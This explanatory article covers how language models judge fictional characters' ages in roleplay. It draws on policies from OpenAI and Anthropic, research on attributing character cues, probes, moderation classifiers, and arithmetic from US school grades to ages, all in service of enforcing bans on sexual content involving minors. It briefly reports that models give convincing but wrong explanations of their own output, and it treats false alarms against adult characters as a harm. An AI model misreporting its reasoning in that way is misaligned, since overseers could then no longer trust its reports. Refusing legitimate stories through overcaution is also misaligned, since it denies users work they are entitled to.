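# How language models judge a fictional character's age in text roleplay, and what they do when the signals conflict

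## Why a character's age has to be worked out from the text

Text roleplay is interactive fiction that a person and a language model write together, each usually speaking for one or more characters. A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The story may be a detective case, a fantasy quest or a quarrel between neighbours, and may last ten messages or several thousand. People roleplay on general chat services and on dedicated ones, where they pick a character from a catalogue or write their own.

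The companies that develop the models forbid sexual content about minors, meaning real people or fictional characters under 18. To follow this rule, a model needs at least a rough idea of how old each character is, and many roleplays never give a number. The model can't ask for a document, as a website can when it doubts a user's age, so it has to infer the character's age from details in the story, such as a school year, a description, a way of talking, or a mother who sets a bedtime. Sometimes these details suggest that a character is a minor even though someone has explicitly stated an adult age.

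### The parts of a roleplay

At each step the model receives one long text, and several people may have written parts of it. The first part usually comes from the operator, the company or person who runs a service built on a model and sets its instructions. These instructions, which users seldom see, may set the tone or length of replies, or declare that every character on the service is an adult. Next comes the character card, a description of the character that the model receives before the roleplay begins. It typically contains a name, temperament and history, often with an opening scene and sample dialogue. The card's author may be the operator, the user, or a stranger who published it in the service's catalogue. After that, the user's and the model's turns alternate.

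Any of these parts can add a fact about age. In an invented story set in a detective agency, the operator's instructions state that all characters are adults, and the card introduces Robin as "an adult" who assists the detective Mrs Hale. Later, the user writes that Robin cannot stay for the stake-out because there is homework due in the morning. The model then has Robin ask Mrs Hale for a note to give the teacher. Nobody set out to make Robin a schoolchild, but a reader who opened the story at this point would probably take Robin for one. The model added the note itself, and from the next turn on it has to judge Robin's age from text that includes the note.

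OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks these parts by authority. "Root" rules, which come only from the document itself, rank highest, followed by OpenAI's system messages, instructions from developers (the operators, in roleplay), and instructions from users. The model's earlier messages have no authority. The ranking covers only instructions, and a line about homework is part of the story, so the ranking does not settle how much that line should count against a line in the card.

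The word "adult" in Robin's card is both a description of Robin and an instruction to the model about how to treat Robin. The instruction ranks below the root rules, so it cannot permit anything they forbid. The word is also evidence of Robin's age, and in most stories it is good evidence, because most people who write that a character is an adult mean it.

Some evidence of a character's age may also be missing from the text the model sees. OpenAI says that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the service shortens it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant material, possibly without the user knowing. A birthday party in the first chapter could be lost this way.

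### The developers' written rules

Sexual content involving minors is the only kind of content that OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists as "prohibited", and the rule applies "whether fictional or real". It is a root rule, so neither an operator nor a user can switch it off. With most other restricted or sensitive material, the model may translate or summarise a passage the user supplies, even if it would not write that passage itself. This exception does not cover sexual content involving minors, which matters in roleplay because so much of the text comes from a character card or a pasted chapter. The model may still discuss the subject factually and without graphic detail, for instance in education or when someone recounts harm they have suffered.

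OpenAI treats erotica about adults differently. Its models do not write it by default, but that rule is one level lower, where OpenAI can change it. In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to allow such material in age-appropriate settings. The more a service permits for adult characters, the more important it is to tell them from minors. A mistake about Robin's age would change very little on a service that allows no romance.

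Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a broader ban. Its *Usage Policy* forbids users to generate sexually explicit content, whatever the characters' ages. Age still matters, because the policy also forbids users to "fetishize or sexualize minors, including in fictional settings or via roleplay with the model", and separately forbids roleplay that promotes pedophilic relationships. Those clauses can apply to a scene that contains nothing explicit. For example, a courtship that the policy would allow between two adult colleagues breaks it if one of them is fifteen. The mention of fiction seems to be a later addition. An older version of the policy had only the words "Fetishize minors" at this point, although its clause on relationships also named roleplay.

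Anthropic and OpenAI both apply their policies to developers who build on their technology as well as to individual users. Anthropic's child safety guidance for developers applies the ban to every platform built on its models, regardless of size or purpose.

Anthropic and OpenAI both define a minor as anyone under 18. Anthropic's definition applies "regardless of jurisdiction", so it holds even if a story is set in a country where people come of age at 16. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, use the phrase "anyone under 18", while the rule in the *Model Spec* uses the word "minors" without giving an age.

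Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policies explain how to determine a character's age when nobody has stated it. Anthropic's define a minor by a numerical age, while OpenAI's do not mention fictional characters and refer to roleplay only in a list about teenagers' own use of the products. The closest guidance is an example in OpenAI's *Model Spec* of a request that the model should refuse. The user gives no age for the younger character but calls him "a high-school freshman", which in the United States means a first-year student, usually 14 or 15. The model's reply treats this as content involving a minor. So a school year can be enough for OpenAI, at least when nothing else in the request suggests the character is an adult.

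That makes it an easy case. If the user had added that the freshman was an adult, the model would have needed a way to choose between the two descriptions, and the example does not give one. The blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* about many of the new examples in the October 2026 edition, saying that their answers are "overdetermined" and that a model learns little from them about difficult cases. xAI gives its model guidance on the words "teenage" and "girl", and some laws include tests for how old a depicted person appears, but neither is a general method for reading a story.

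OpenAI has revised the *Model Spec* several times since the 2025 wording. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. thezvi compared the two versions and found the "red-line principles" unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. The 2025 red lines include the creation of child sexual abuse material but do not mention fiction. The fact that the red lines are unchanged is good evidence that the ban continues, but weaker evidence about the exact wording of the clause on fictional characters.

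Anthropic also guides its models with a written "constitution". In thezvi's comparison, it emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on rules of action. Even so, Anthropic's usage policy is as absolute about minors as anything OpenAI has published. But a model that applies an absolute ban perfectly can still go wrong if it misjudges a character's age.

A character's age is separate from the user's age. OpenAI addresses the user's age in its Under-18 Principles, which its *Model Release Notes* describe as guidance for conversations with teenagers aged 13 to 17.

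### What a scene may contain

None of these rules bans child characters from fiction. A model may write a school story, a family saga or an adventure with a ten-year-old hero, and it may speak as the ten-year-old. Anthropic forbids "content designed to impersonate a minor", but as part of its ban on grooming, which is very different from voicing a child in an adventure story. Painful subjects are also allowed. In the freshman example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the model refuses the request, then offers a related story about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences, without sexual detail.

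The model therefore does not need to settle every character's age before it can write. A scene where Robin chases a forger across the rooftops reads much the same whether Robin is 14 or 40, so the model can leave Robin's age open while the story stays with the chase. If the user then writes that Robin and a colleague have fallen in love, the model has to work out Robin's age from details that people wrote for other reasons, such as the homework that was probably there to get Robin out of the stake-out.

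The model has to determine whether Robin is under 18, and how certain that judgment can be, given what the scene is about to contain. For most purposes, it doesn't matter whether Robin is 25 or 45, or 9 or 13. The hard cases are characters close to 18, where one school year can separate a minor from an adult, and stories whose details conflict.

### Stated age, implied age and two kinds of error

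A stated age is one given outright for a character, as a number or in a phrase such as "an adult". Robin's appears in the card and again in the operator's blanket declaration. An implied age is the age a reader would infer from the rest of the text, leaving the stated age aside. It is usually a range, which may be wide. For Robin it might be between 11 and 17.

A model infers a character's age from cues, which are any details in the text that make one age more likely than another. Some cues are much stronger than others. Homework alone is weak evidence, because adults take evening classes and study for professional exams. The note for the teacher is stronger, because an adult who misses a class does not normally ask her employer to excuse her. Together the two details fit a schoolchild much better than a working adult, so the implied age conflicts with the stated age.

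The model can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is treating a minor as an adult. This happens if Robin is a schoolchild whom the card mislabels, and the model goes along with the love story because the card contains the word "adult". A false alarm is treating an adult as a minor. Suppose Robin is 26 and spends two evenings a week at a police college, where a strict instructor wants every absence explained in writing. The model raises a false alarm if it refuses to let Robin accept a marriage proposal.

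Both definitions assume that there is a fact about how old Robin is. A birth certificate would settle a living person's age, but Robin's age is whatever the story makes it, and this story has at least three authors, one of them the model. Sometimes a later passage explains the oddity, as the police college does, and sometimes the authors never agreed on an age. A workable standard is the age a careful reader would give the character after reading everything, including the card and instructions. Careful readers will disagree about some stories, and in those it may be impossible to say whether the model made an error.

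A model can easily miss fewer minors by mistaking more adults for minors, and the reverse. If it took every mention of homework as proof of childhood, it would seldom miss a minor, but it would also mistake graduate students, apprentices and adults in evening classes for minors. Accepting every stated age without looking further would cause few false alarms about characters labelled as adults, but the model would then miss every minor labelled as an adult.

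The two errors also differ in their consequences. A miss can lead to a breach of the rule OpenAI ranks as its strictest. A false alarm spoils a legitimate story and may insult the person writing it. If the company's monitoring repeats the model's misreading, the user may also be penalized, since Anthropic reserves the right to warn users or suspend their accounts on suspicion of a violation. OpenAI lets users appeal enforcement they think is mistaken. Few people would weigh the two errors equally, but false alarms still do harm, and the difference doesn't justify raising one at the slightest doubt.

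Little is known about how often current models make either error. The written rules cannot show this, because they describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, and CNA reported the same admission about the 2026 edition. Few published studies test roleplay in which a fictional character's stated age conflicts with the other cues. A proper test would need a large set of stories, several readers to judge each character's age independently, and a record of what the model did when age began to matter. Most of the available evidence comes from work on related questions in linguistics, literary studies and law, and from tests of language models on other tasks.

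## How a model forms an estimate of a character's age

To estimate a character's age, a reader must find the cues, assign each to a character, combine them, and apply the result to what follows. Older programs for analysing stories took steps like these one after another, so their developers could measure each separately. A language model processes the whole text to produce a reply, and the steps may overlap. Distinguishing the steps still helps to trace a mistake, because the same wrong reply can come from missing a cue or from assigning it to the wrong character.

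Cues go to the wrong person most easily when a parent and a child share a scene, as in this invented one:

> Petra came down to the kitchen while Joan was buttering toast. She had a maths test at nine and had hardly slept. "Did you sign the form?" "It's on the fridge." "And the money for the trip?" Joan looked at the clock. Her shift at the hospital started in half an hour.

Most readers will take Petra for a schoolchild and Joan for her mother, although the scene states neither an age nor a relationship.

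### Finding the cues

Writers can name a trait outright or show it indirectly. *PORTRAYAL* (Hoque, Kraus and colleagues, 2023), which describes a tool for analysing characters, uses four indirect methods listed by the literary theorist Shlomith Rimmon-Kenan: actions, speech, external appearance and environment. Environment includes the people around a character as well as the house and street. In the kitchen scene, almost all the clues to Petra's age come from what she has to do that day and from having someone at home who signs forms.

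A program that searched for words such as "school" and "homework" would find nothing in this scene. Adding "maths test" to its list would help here, but a word list would be little help with "Did you sign the form?", because the form could equally be a tax return. *LLM_annotate* (2026), which presents software for studying fictional characters, argues for using language models instead of word lists because the signs of some attributes are too varied and context-dependent for a list to capture.

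*Show, Don't Tell* (Jaipersaud, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of language models on such indirect evidence. It tests LIIPA, a set of prompting methods, on 2,000 short stories. GPT and Claude models wrote the stories, with instructions to convey each character's intellect, appearance and power only through actions, decisions and interactions. A Gemini model then rated each character as low, neutral or high on the three traits, where "neutral" meant that the story gave too little information. Accuracy was highest when the model saw the whole story and was asked for the rating directly. It was lower when the model first listed a character's attributes and a different model rated the character from the list. It was lower still when the lists came from single sentences, though still higher than that of an older program for commonsense inference.

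The kitchen scene shows why methods that judge one sentence at a time do worse. "It's on the fridge" is evidence of age only for a reader who remembers the question before it. Adding characters to a story also hurt these methods more than it hurt whole-story methods. But whole-story methods lost accuracy as stories grew longer, which Jaipersaud and colleagues tentatively attributed to information overload. Most of their stories had 5 to 30 sentences, far fewer than a typical roleplay.

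LIIPA did not test age. The models were instructed to omit age and other demographic details from the stories so that these could not affect the ratings. Characters also had labels such as "Protagonist1", which avoid much of the confusion over names that occurs in ordinary fiction. The models are also two years old now, so the ranking of the methods is more likely to hold today than the error rates.

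### Deciding whose cue it is

*From Speaker Identification to Affective Analysis* (Iosif and Mishra, 2014) describes a system built to help choose synthetic voices for the characters in children's stories. Before the system could estimate a speaker's age, it had to work out who spoke each line. When the story named the speaker, the system used the grammar to identify them. When there was only a pronoun that the software could not resolve, it searched the preceding paragraphs for the nearest character of the right gender. That rule would pick Joan as the "She" in "She had a maths test at nine".

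When a line had no named speaker, the system instead gathered the likely speakers, chose one to begin, and alternated between them. If it began the kitchen dialogue with Joan, it would swap the speakers of all three lines, and Petra would become the person who signs forms. Over 17 stories, the system attributed quotes with a precision of about 0.85, so roughly 15 in 100 attributions were wrong.

When a model attributes a cue to the wrong character, it distorts its age estimates for two characters. If it attributes the maths test to Joan, it loses its best evidence that Petra is a pupil and gains a reason to think Joan is younger. Its estimate for Joan will probably hold, because her job is strong evidence that she is an adult. Its estimate for Petra is more likely to change. If the model also attributes the hospital shift to Petra, she has a job and no test, and it may take her for Joan's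 adult housemate, which is a miss.

Newer systems still face this problem. *S-VoCAL* (2026) describes a method for inferring characters' vocal attributes from novels. It finds every mention of a character's name or nickname, takes a 200-word window around each, and selects the ten passages most relevant to a question such as whether the character is a child, a teenager, an adult or a senior. But a window around "Petra" would contain the whole kitchen scene, including Joan's shift, and the model would still have to decide whose shift it was.

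A system can also mistake one character for several. *NarrativePlay* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) turned novels into interactive stories, using an early ChatGPT model to extract the characters. In *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, 21% of the extracted characters were duplicates. In *Murder on the Orient Express*, where people hide who they are, the figure was 41%, and one woman appeared as "Mrs Caroline Hubbard", as "elderly American lady" and under her real name, Linda Arden. The system stored separate memories for each entry. If a story called Petra "the new goalkeeper" in its next chapter, a system with this fault would treat the goalkeeper as a new character and have no earlier evidence of the goalkeeper's age. The software read the novels in pieces because its model could accept only short inputs. Models that read a whole book at once may do better, so these rates are a poor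 guide to how often current systems make this mistake.

Roleplay makes it somewhat easier to tell which character an age cue belongs to, since each turn usually comes from a known author. But a single turn can include dialogue from several characters, and the model often narrates for everyone in the scene.

### Combining the cues

Iosif and Mishra estimated characters' ages from speech alone, using features such as punctuation, pronouns, long words and short sequences of words. Their system chose among four age bands and was right at best 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The task was difficult for people too. Four annotators agreed on 70% of the labels, even though they could look the characters up. When the researchers also accepted the neighbouring band, the system's accuracy rose to 89%. That is good enough for choosing a voice, but not for deciding whether a character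 is a minor, because even a correct "young adult" label covers ages 16 to 35.

The purpose of a system also determines what it does when the text gives no evidence. Zhao and colleagues needed a face and a voice for every character, so they told the model to make an educated guess when the story lacked details, and their prompt for voices offered four ages with no option for "unknown". Guessing suits a portrait, but in a roleplay the model could treat the guess as fact and build on it in later turns. The "neutral" rating in LIIPA avoids this by letting a model report that the evidence in a story is inconclusive.

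A model's guesses can also be circular. It might assume that Petra is unmarried because she seems young, and later count her being unmarried as evidence of youth. *StereoTales* (2026), which examines stereotypes in generated stories, includes a prompt designed to prevent this. The model must write down its evidence before it fills in a character's attributes, and may not derive one attribute from another. It may call a character a student because she is studying for a university exam, but not because she is young. A model estimating age cannot follow that rule strictly, since being a pupil is among the best evidence of being a child, but it can still avoid circular reasoning by inferring that Petra is a pupil from the maths test rather than from an earlier guess about her age.

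A model can notice a cue, attribute it to the right person, and still misjudge that person's age. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a test in which six models had to match answers to authors aged 17, 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 assigned the 17-year-old's answer correctly in 33 of 36 trials. DeepSeek V4 did so in 4 of 42, and mostly attributed the answer to the 28-year-old. The weaker models seem to have associated formal, hedged phrasing with older writers, and this teenager wrote that way. The result shows how a plausible association can produce the same error repeatedly, but it concerns one answer by one person, so it is little evidence of which model judges age better in general.

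### Knowing the age and writing accordingly

When asked out of character, a model may correctly say that Petra is about 12 but still have her drive Joan to the hospital in its next turn. This can happen because answering a question about a story and continuing the story are different tasks.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, measured a gap of this kind. In a typical scene, two people say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. The model plays a bystander and is told that this character does not know Spanish. When a companion asks what the two people said, the bystander should not know. Other scenes involve speech the character cannot hear, actions it cannot see and private messages it cannot read.

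A character might name the right object by luck, so each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang counted how often replies named their own scene's hidden fact and subtracted how often they named the twin's. This cancels out lucky guesses and leaves the rate at which characters use knowledge they should not have. Across 11 open-weight models, that rate was 67 percentage points for speech the character could not understand and 72 for speech it could not hear.

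In a separate call, Zhang asked the models out of character whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For the language scenes, ten of the 11 models answered correctly at least 87% of the time, but the rate of forbidden knowledge was still 68 points in the scenes they got right. In one reply, the character complained of not understanding a word, then added that it was something about the parking lot. Two models often misread the scenes with unheard speech, so part of the figure for those scenes reflects misunderstanding.

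The leading commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point in the main tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 10. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the scene only listed the languages the character knew, but fell to 3 when Zhang allowed it more reasoning before the reply. Two commercial models got worse after several incidental changes to the scene's layout and description, rising from about zero to 13 and 21 points. So a service that tested its model with only one style of character card would learn little about how it handles other styles.

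A character's age did not matter in any of the study's scenes, and the characters erred by using information they should have ignored. A model that fails to account for Petra being 12 makes the opposite error. In both cases, though, the input contains a fact about the character, and the model can state that fact when asked but writes text that is inconsistent with it. The study therefore supports only the limited conclusion that a correct answer to "How old is Petra?" is weak evidence that the model will write her as a child.

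The remedies don't apply as well to age. The most effective one was removing whatever the character could not perceive from the model's input, which lowered the average rate in one set of scenes from 61 points to zero. Deleting text can't fix Petra's age, so the nearest equivalent is to add a plain statement of her age to the input. Plain statements had mixed success in Zhang's tests. A sentence saying that the character did not speak the language lowered the rate by 33 points on average, but left six of the 11 models between 39 and 69.

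### Looking for an age inside the model

A more direct approach would be to look for an estimate of age inside the model rather than in what it writes. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain information about that property.

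Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to identify a chatbot user's age group from the internal activations of Llama-2-Chat, an open-weight model. They generated 4,000 conversations in which a model played a user under 13, from 13 to 17, from 18 to 64, or over 64. They added "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation and trained the probes on the activations at the end of that phrase. The best probe identified the right age group for 98% of the test conversations.

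Garg (2026) re-examined this result in *How High Is 0.6?* and found that a simple classifier also scored 98% using only the words and letter sequences of the conversations, without access to the model's internals. The invented users had in effect been told to reveal their age, and their wording indicated it. Garg concludes that the probe's accuracy does not establish whether the model represents a user's age.

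A second experiment by Chen and colleagues avoids this objection. They shifted the model's internal numbers towards "adolescent" or "older adult" while it answered 30 questions. For every question, GPT-4 could tell which answer was meant for the adolescent and which for the older adult. Something age-related inside the model can therefore affect its replies, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model forms a good estimate of age from ordinary writing or relies on that estimate.

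In a roleplay, a probe would have to distinguish the user's age from each character's. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) comes closer to this situation because it studies the nationality of a persona that the model adopts while writing, though the texts are academic. It repeats the standard warning that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. For probes of users' demographics, *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) adds a "no information" class for people who have revealed nothing, whom the probe would otherwise have to assign to a group.

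A model may also not store a character's age in any single place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 does not consistently keep a complete record of the state of several boxes in its activations for the latest word. If characters' ages work the same way, the model keeps no running list in which Petra is 12 and Joan is 40, and must gather the evidence again whenever an age matters. Research on fiction has not yet examined individual characters. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found components that respond to how story-like a text is and showed that disabling some of them impaired story completion, but they did not look for characters' ages.

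A fair test could use pairs of scenes like the kitchen scene, identical except that Petra and Joan swap names. Both versions would contain the same words suggesting childhood, so a classifier that only counted words would have little basis for identifying the child. If a probe could still identify her, that would be good evidence that the model had connected the cues to a particular character.

### Where a service can make the estimate

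The model that writes the story is the obvious candidate to judge a character's age. It has the character card and the recent turns, and it can act early, for instance by keeping Petra's part suitable for a 12-year-old long before the story comes close to breaking a rule. But it has to do this while producing good fiction in the voice the user asked for, and the gap Zhang measured appears in this situation.

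A service can instead pass the text to a separate classifier, a model that only sorts content into categories. OpenAI's moderation service has one category for sexual content and another, "sexual/minors", for sexual content that includes someone under 18. Meta's Llama Guard 4, an open-weight classifier from 2025, likewise separates "Sexual Content" from "Child Sexual Exploitation", which it defines in terms of the sexual abuse of children. Neither of these child categories estimates a character's age, and their short definitions don't explain how to establish it. Petra's breakfast should score close to zero on both because nothing sexual happens in it, although she is plainly a child. A low score is therefore no reason for the writing model to think the characters are adults. A classifier also needs the card and the relevant history as well as the latest turn, because it can judge only the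 text it receives.

The third option is a reasoning model that receives a written policy along with the text and reasons about both before classifying the text. OpenAI released open-weight models of this kind, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. The policy could say what to do when a character card calls someone an adult but the story shows her taking a school test, and the service could revise that rule without training a new model. Reasoning takes time and computing power, and OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate.

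Written reasoning also lets a human reviewer check each step and see, for example, that the model attributed the hospital shift to Petra. But this reasoning is imperfect evidence of how the model reached its verdict. Chen and colleagues point to earlier findings that language models often give convincing but wrong explanations of their own output. In role-play, most of the open-weight models that Zhang tested with extra reasoning improved little or not at all.

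A service can use more than one of these, with a lightweight classifier reading everything and a reasoning model handling uncertain cases. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because they all read the same story and have learned from similar text. If "She had a maths test" misleads the writing model, it may well also mislead the model that checks its output.

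## Numbers, birth dates and school years

In the kitchen scene, Petra's maths test shows that she goes to school but not which year she is in. If Joan had mentioned that Petra was in seventh grade, a reader could have worked out her age to within about a year. Stated ages, birth dates and birthdays also allow this kind of arithmetic, so they are easier to check than most cues. Each still leaves a range of possible ages, so a character close to 18 could be either a minor or an adult.

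### Ages, dates and birthdays

An age in whole years covers twelve months. A character who "is 17" may have had her birthday yesterday or may turn 18 tomorrow, and is a minor either way. Words are less exact than numbers, and "teenager" can mean anyone from 13 to 19, including adults of 18 and 19. A number in the text may also not be the character's present age. "She was seventeen when the mill closed" gives a past age, and "she has fished here since she was twelve" shows only that she is at least 12 now.

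If a story gives full dates for both the character's birth and the current scene, the character's exact age is the story year minus the birth year, less one if the birthday has not yet come that year. If it gives only the years, two ages are possible. For example, a character born in 2008 is 17 or 18 in a story set in 2026.

Many roleplays have no story date, and a model that assumes today's date can get a character's age wrong. Suppose someone wrote a character card in 2023 about a schoolgirl born in 2006, meaning her to be 16 or 17. If the card is still in the service's catalogue in 2026, calculating her age from the current year gives 19 or 20, even though the story hasn't moved forward. If the model has the date the card was written, that year is a better guide to the intended age.

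An age given relative to another character's leaves a wider range. Suppose a character named Bea has a 20-year-old brother who is "three years older". Subtraction makes her 17, but he could be almost 21, and people round the gap between siblings, so "three years" might mean anything from two and a half to three and a half. Bea could be as young as 16 and a half or as old as 18 and a half. If the story gave her brother's age only by comparison with a cousin's, the range would grow by about a year. Twins are an exception because they have no age gap to round.

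A birthday mentioned in passing can show a character's age very precisely. If Bea turned 17 last week, she will be a minor for another 51 weeks. If her friends are planning her eighteenth birthday party, she is probably still 17. "My birthday is in March" doesn't establish her age by itself, but it becomes useful once the reader knows her school year.

### From grade to age

School systems differ between countries, and the example here is the United States. Most states require a child to be 5 by a cutoff date to start kindergarten, according to *State K-3 Policies* (2020). The cutoff is often 1 September, as shown in *Types of state and district requirements for kindergarten entrance and attendance*, a table for 2018 from the National Center for Education Statistics, a federal agency. With that cutoff, the age of a child who starts on time and moves up every year is the grade number plus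 five on 1 September, and plus six by the end of the following August.

| School year | Usual age on 1 September | Usual age by the following 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 5 | 6 |
| Grade 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Grade 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Grade 9 (freshman) | 14 | 15 |
| Grade 10 (sophomore) | 15 | 16 |
| Grade 11 (junior) | 16 | 17 |
| Grade 12 (senior) | 17 | 18 |
| First year of college (freshman) | 18 | 19 |

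Not every child follows this schedule. Some parents delay kindergarten by a year. In autumn 2010, the parents of about 7% of boys and 5% of girls did so, according to Education Week's *To start kindergarten, or not to start kindergarten?* (2017). Several states also allow exemptions from the cutoff date, and some pupils repeat or skip a grade. The proportion of older pupils also varies by region. In 2008–09, 7% of public-school eighth-graders in the South were born in 1993, compared with 1% in the West, according to NCES's *Appendix G2 LTT 2012 Sampling Design*. Most of their classmates were born in 1994 or 1995.

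A stated age that is one year out of step with a grade is only a minor conflict. NCES's *Long-Term Trend Age Distribution Fractions for the Age 17 Sample* estimates that, among 16-year-olds in high school in October 2000, about 65% were in eleventh grade, 25% in tenth, and 5% each in ninth and twelfth. A character card can therefore describe a 16-year-old tenth-grader without explaining the combination.

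### Why twelfth grade is different

Most pupils turn 18 during or just after twelfth grade, so the grade alone cannot show whether a character is a minor. NCES also estimated the number of twelfth-graders in the 2001–02 school year by birth date. Based on those dates, about 147,000 pupils were 16 at the end of September 2001, 1,984,000 were 17, 559,000 were 18 and 45,000 were 19. So about 22% were adults within weeks of starting the year.

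Suppose that the only evidence of Bea's age in a story is that she is in twelfth grade. If birthdays fall evenly through the year and the mix of pupils stays the same, about one twelfth-grader in four is 18 by mid-October, and about two in three are by mid-May. If the story never mentions the month, the relevant figure is the average over the school year, which is a little under half.

A twelfth-grader with a March birthday, like Bea, is 17 in October and 18 in May on the usual schedule. Bea might already be 18 in October if she started school late or repeated a year, as roughly one in five of her classmates did. By May she is very probably at least 18, because only a pupil who was young for the grade would still be 17.

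The enrolment figures are 25 years old, and some states have changed their entry dates since then, so today's proportions may differ somewhat. The figures also describe real pupils, while a writer who invents a twelfth-grader does not pick her at random from the school population and may never have thought about her birthday. Still, the figures are good enough to show that "twelfth-grader" alone is a poor reason to treat someone as an adult, since about a third of twelfth-graders are minors even in May. If the card gives Bea's age as 18, her grade is consistent with that but adds little support.

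Tenth-graders are rarely 18. NCES estimates ages in one grade by taking the pattern in another and shifting it by a year for each grade between them, which it calls "only a rough approximation of reality". Among about 3.5 million public-school eighth-graders in 2008–09, about 0.3% were already 16 at New Year, going by the birth years that NCES lists. Shifting that pattern by two grades gives an estimate that about 0.3% of tenth-graders are 18 at New Year. By the end of May the proportion might reach 2%. Pupils who repeat ninth or tenth grade would raise it, and older pupils who drop out would lower it, but neither effect is likely to make 18-year-old tenth-graders common, so a card that describes one contains a real conflict between the stated age and the school year.

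Adults sometimes attend high school. *Older Students Make Presence Felt in Classes* (Portner, 1996) described a senior in Boston who was about to turn 20 and took her two-year-old daughter to day care before lessons. Pupils with disabilities may also stay longer. The Georgia Department of Education (2024) listed 705 21-year-olds among the pupils who left its special-education programmes in the 2023 fiscal year. In fiction, an author who makes a high-school pupil 20 will usually give a reason, because readers would otherwise assume that she is younger. Taking a child to day care or returning to school after some years at work would make the stated age much easier to believe.

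### Words that fit more than one age

The American names for school years cover both high school and college. A "freshman" may be 14 or 18, a "sophomore" 15 or 19, and a "junior" 16 or 20. "Senior" can also describe a pensioner or a rank at work, as in "senior accountant". Adding "high-school", as the user did in OpenAI's example, removes the ambiguity. Without it, a reader has to look for other details. A dormitory or a choice of major suggests college, while a permission slip or a school bus suggests high school.

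"College freshman" is good evidence that a character is an adult or very close to it, and it leaves much less doubt than "high-school senior". It is not a guarantee, because 2.2% of Americans who were 17 in October were already in college, according to *School enrollment status of youths*, a table covering 1997 to 2005. Some of them would have turned 18 within weeks.

The word "student" alone is weak evidence of a character's age. In 2024 the United States had about 17 million high-school students and about 17 million undergraduate and graduate students, according to Women In Academia Report's *A Snapshot of the School Enrollment of Girls and Women in the United States* (2026). Another 32 million children were in first to eighth grade, though people may be more likely to call a seven-year-old a pupil or a child. Many students are well past 18. In 2013, 29.7% of people aged 22 to 24 and 13.3%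 of those aged 25 to 29 were enrolled in school, according to Infoplease's *Percent of Population Enrolled in School, 2013* (2020).

"Class of 2027" refers to the people due to graduate in 2027, so working out a member's age also requires the story's date and the type of school. In October 2026, a member of a high school's class of 2027 is in twelfth grade, usually 17 or 18, and may still be a minor. A member of a college's class of 2027 is in the fourth year and usually 21 or 22. At a reunion in the summer of 2037, most of the high-school graduates will be 27 or 28.

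### Present and past schooling

A school year shows a character's age only if she is in that year when the scene takes place. Stories about adults often mention school too, because characters attend reunions, keep old yearbooks, marry someone they met in tenth grade, or go back to teach. A model that reacts to the word "school" could mistake any of these adults for a pupil.

Verb tense is of limited help because so much fiction uses the past tense for current events in the story. "Nadia went to Westfield High" could mean that she is a pupil there during the story or that she left decades ago. "Nadia had gone to Westfield High" suggests more clearly that she has left. In a roleplay written in the present tense, "Nadia went to Westfield High" normally means that she has left. The model therefore has to identify the story's tense before it can interpret the sentence.

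Many details of school life fit both staff and pupils. "She was late for third period again" could describe a chemistry teacher or a tenth-grader, and the next sentence may settle it by having her take a seat at the back or start writing on the board. Once the story has established that she is a teacher, her training implies a rough minimum age. American teachers usually have a four-year degree, and someone who starts college at 18 finishes at about 22. Lockers, bells and homework elsewhere in the scene are then not evidence that she is a minor.

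Past schooling usually suggests an adult, but the evidence is weaker if the schooling ended recently. A character at her ten-year high-school reunion is about 28. "She left school last year" is much weaker evidence of adulthood. *School enrollment status of youths* reports that 10.0% of those who were 17 in October had dropped out of high school, and another 1.6% had finished it, or earned an equivalent certificate, without going on to college. A character who has left school and works full time in a garage may therefore be a minor. An "alumna" of a middle school may also be only 14. A flashback to an adult's schooldays is a different case, because the scene shows her as a pupil.

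### Driving, voting and drinking

Laws that set a minimum age for an activity give a lower bound on the age of anyone who does it legally. In the United States, most states let people drive alone from about 16, and citizens can vote in federal elections if they are 18 by election day. The minimum age to buy alcohol is 21. A lower bound doesn't show how much older a character is, so one who drives to work could be 16 or 80.

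Of voting, driving and buying wine, only voting has a minimum age of 18. A character who legally voted in the presidential election of November 2024 is at least 19 in a story set in October 2026. A driving licence might rule out a ten-year-old, but 16- and 17-year-olds can hold one, so it does not help to separate minors from adults at the ages where doubt is most common. Buying wine legally would show that a character is well over 18.

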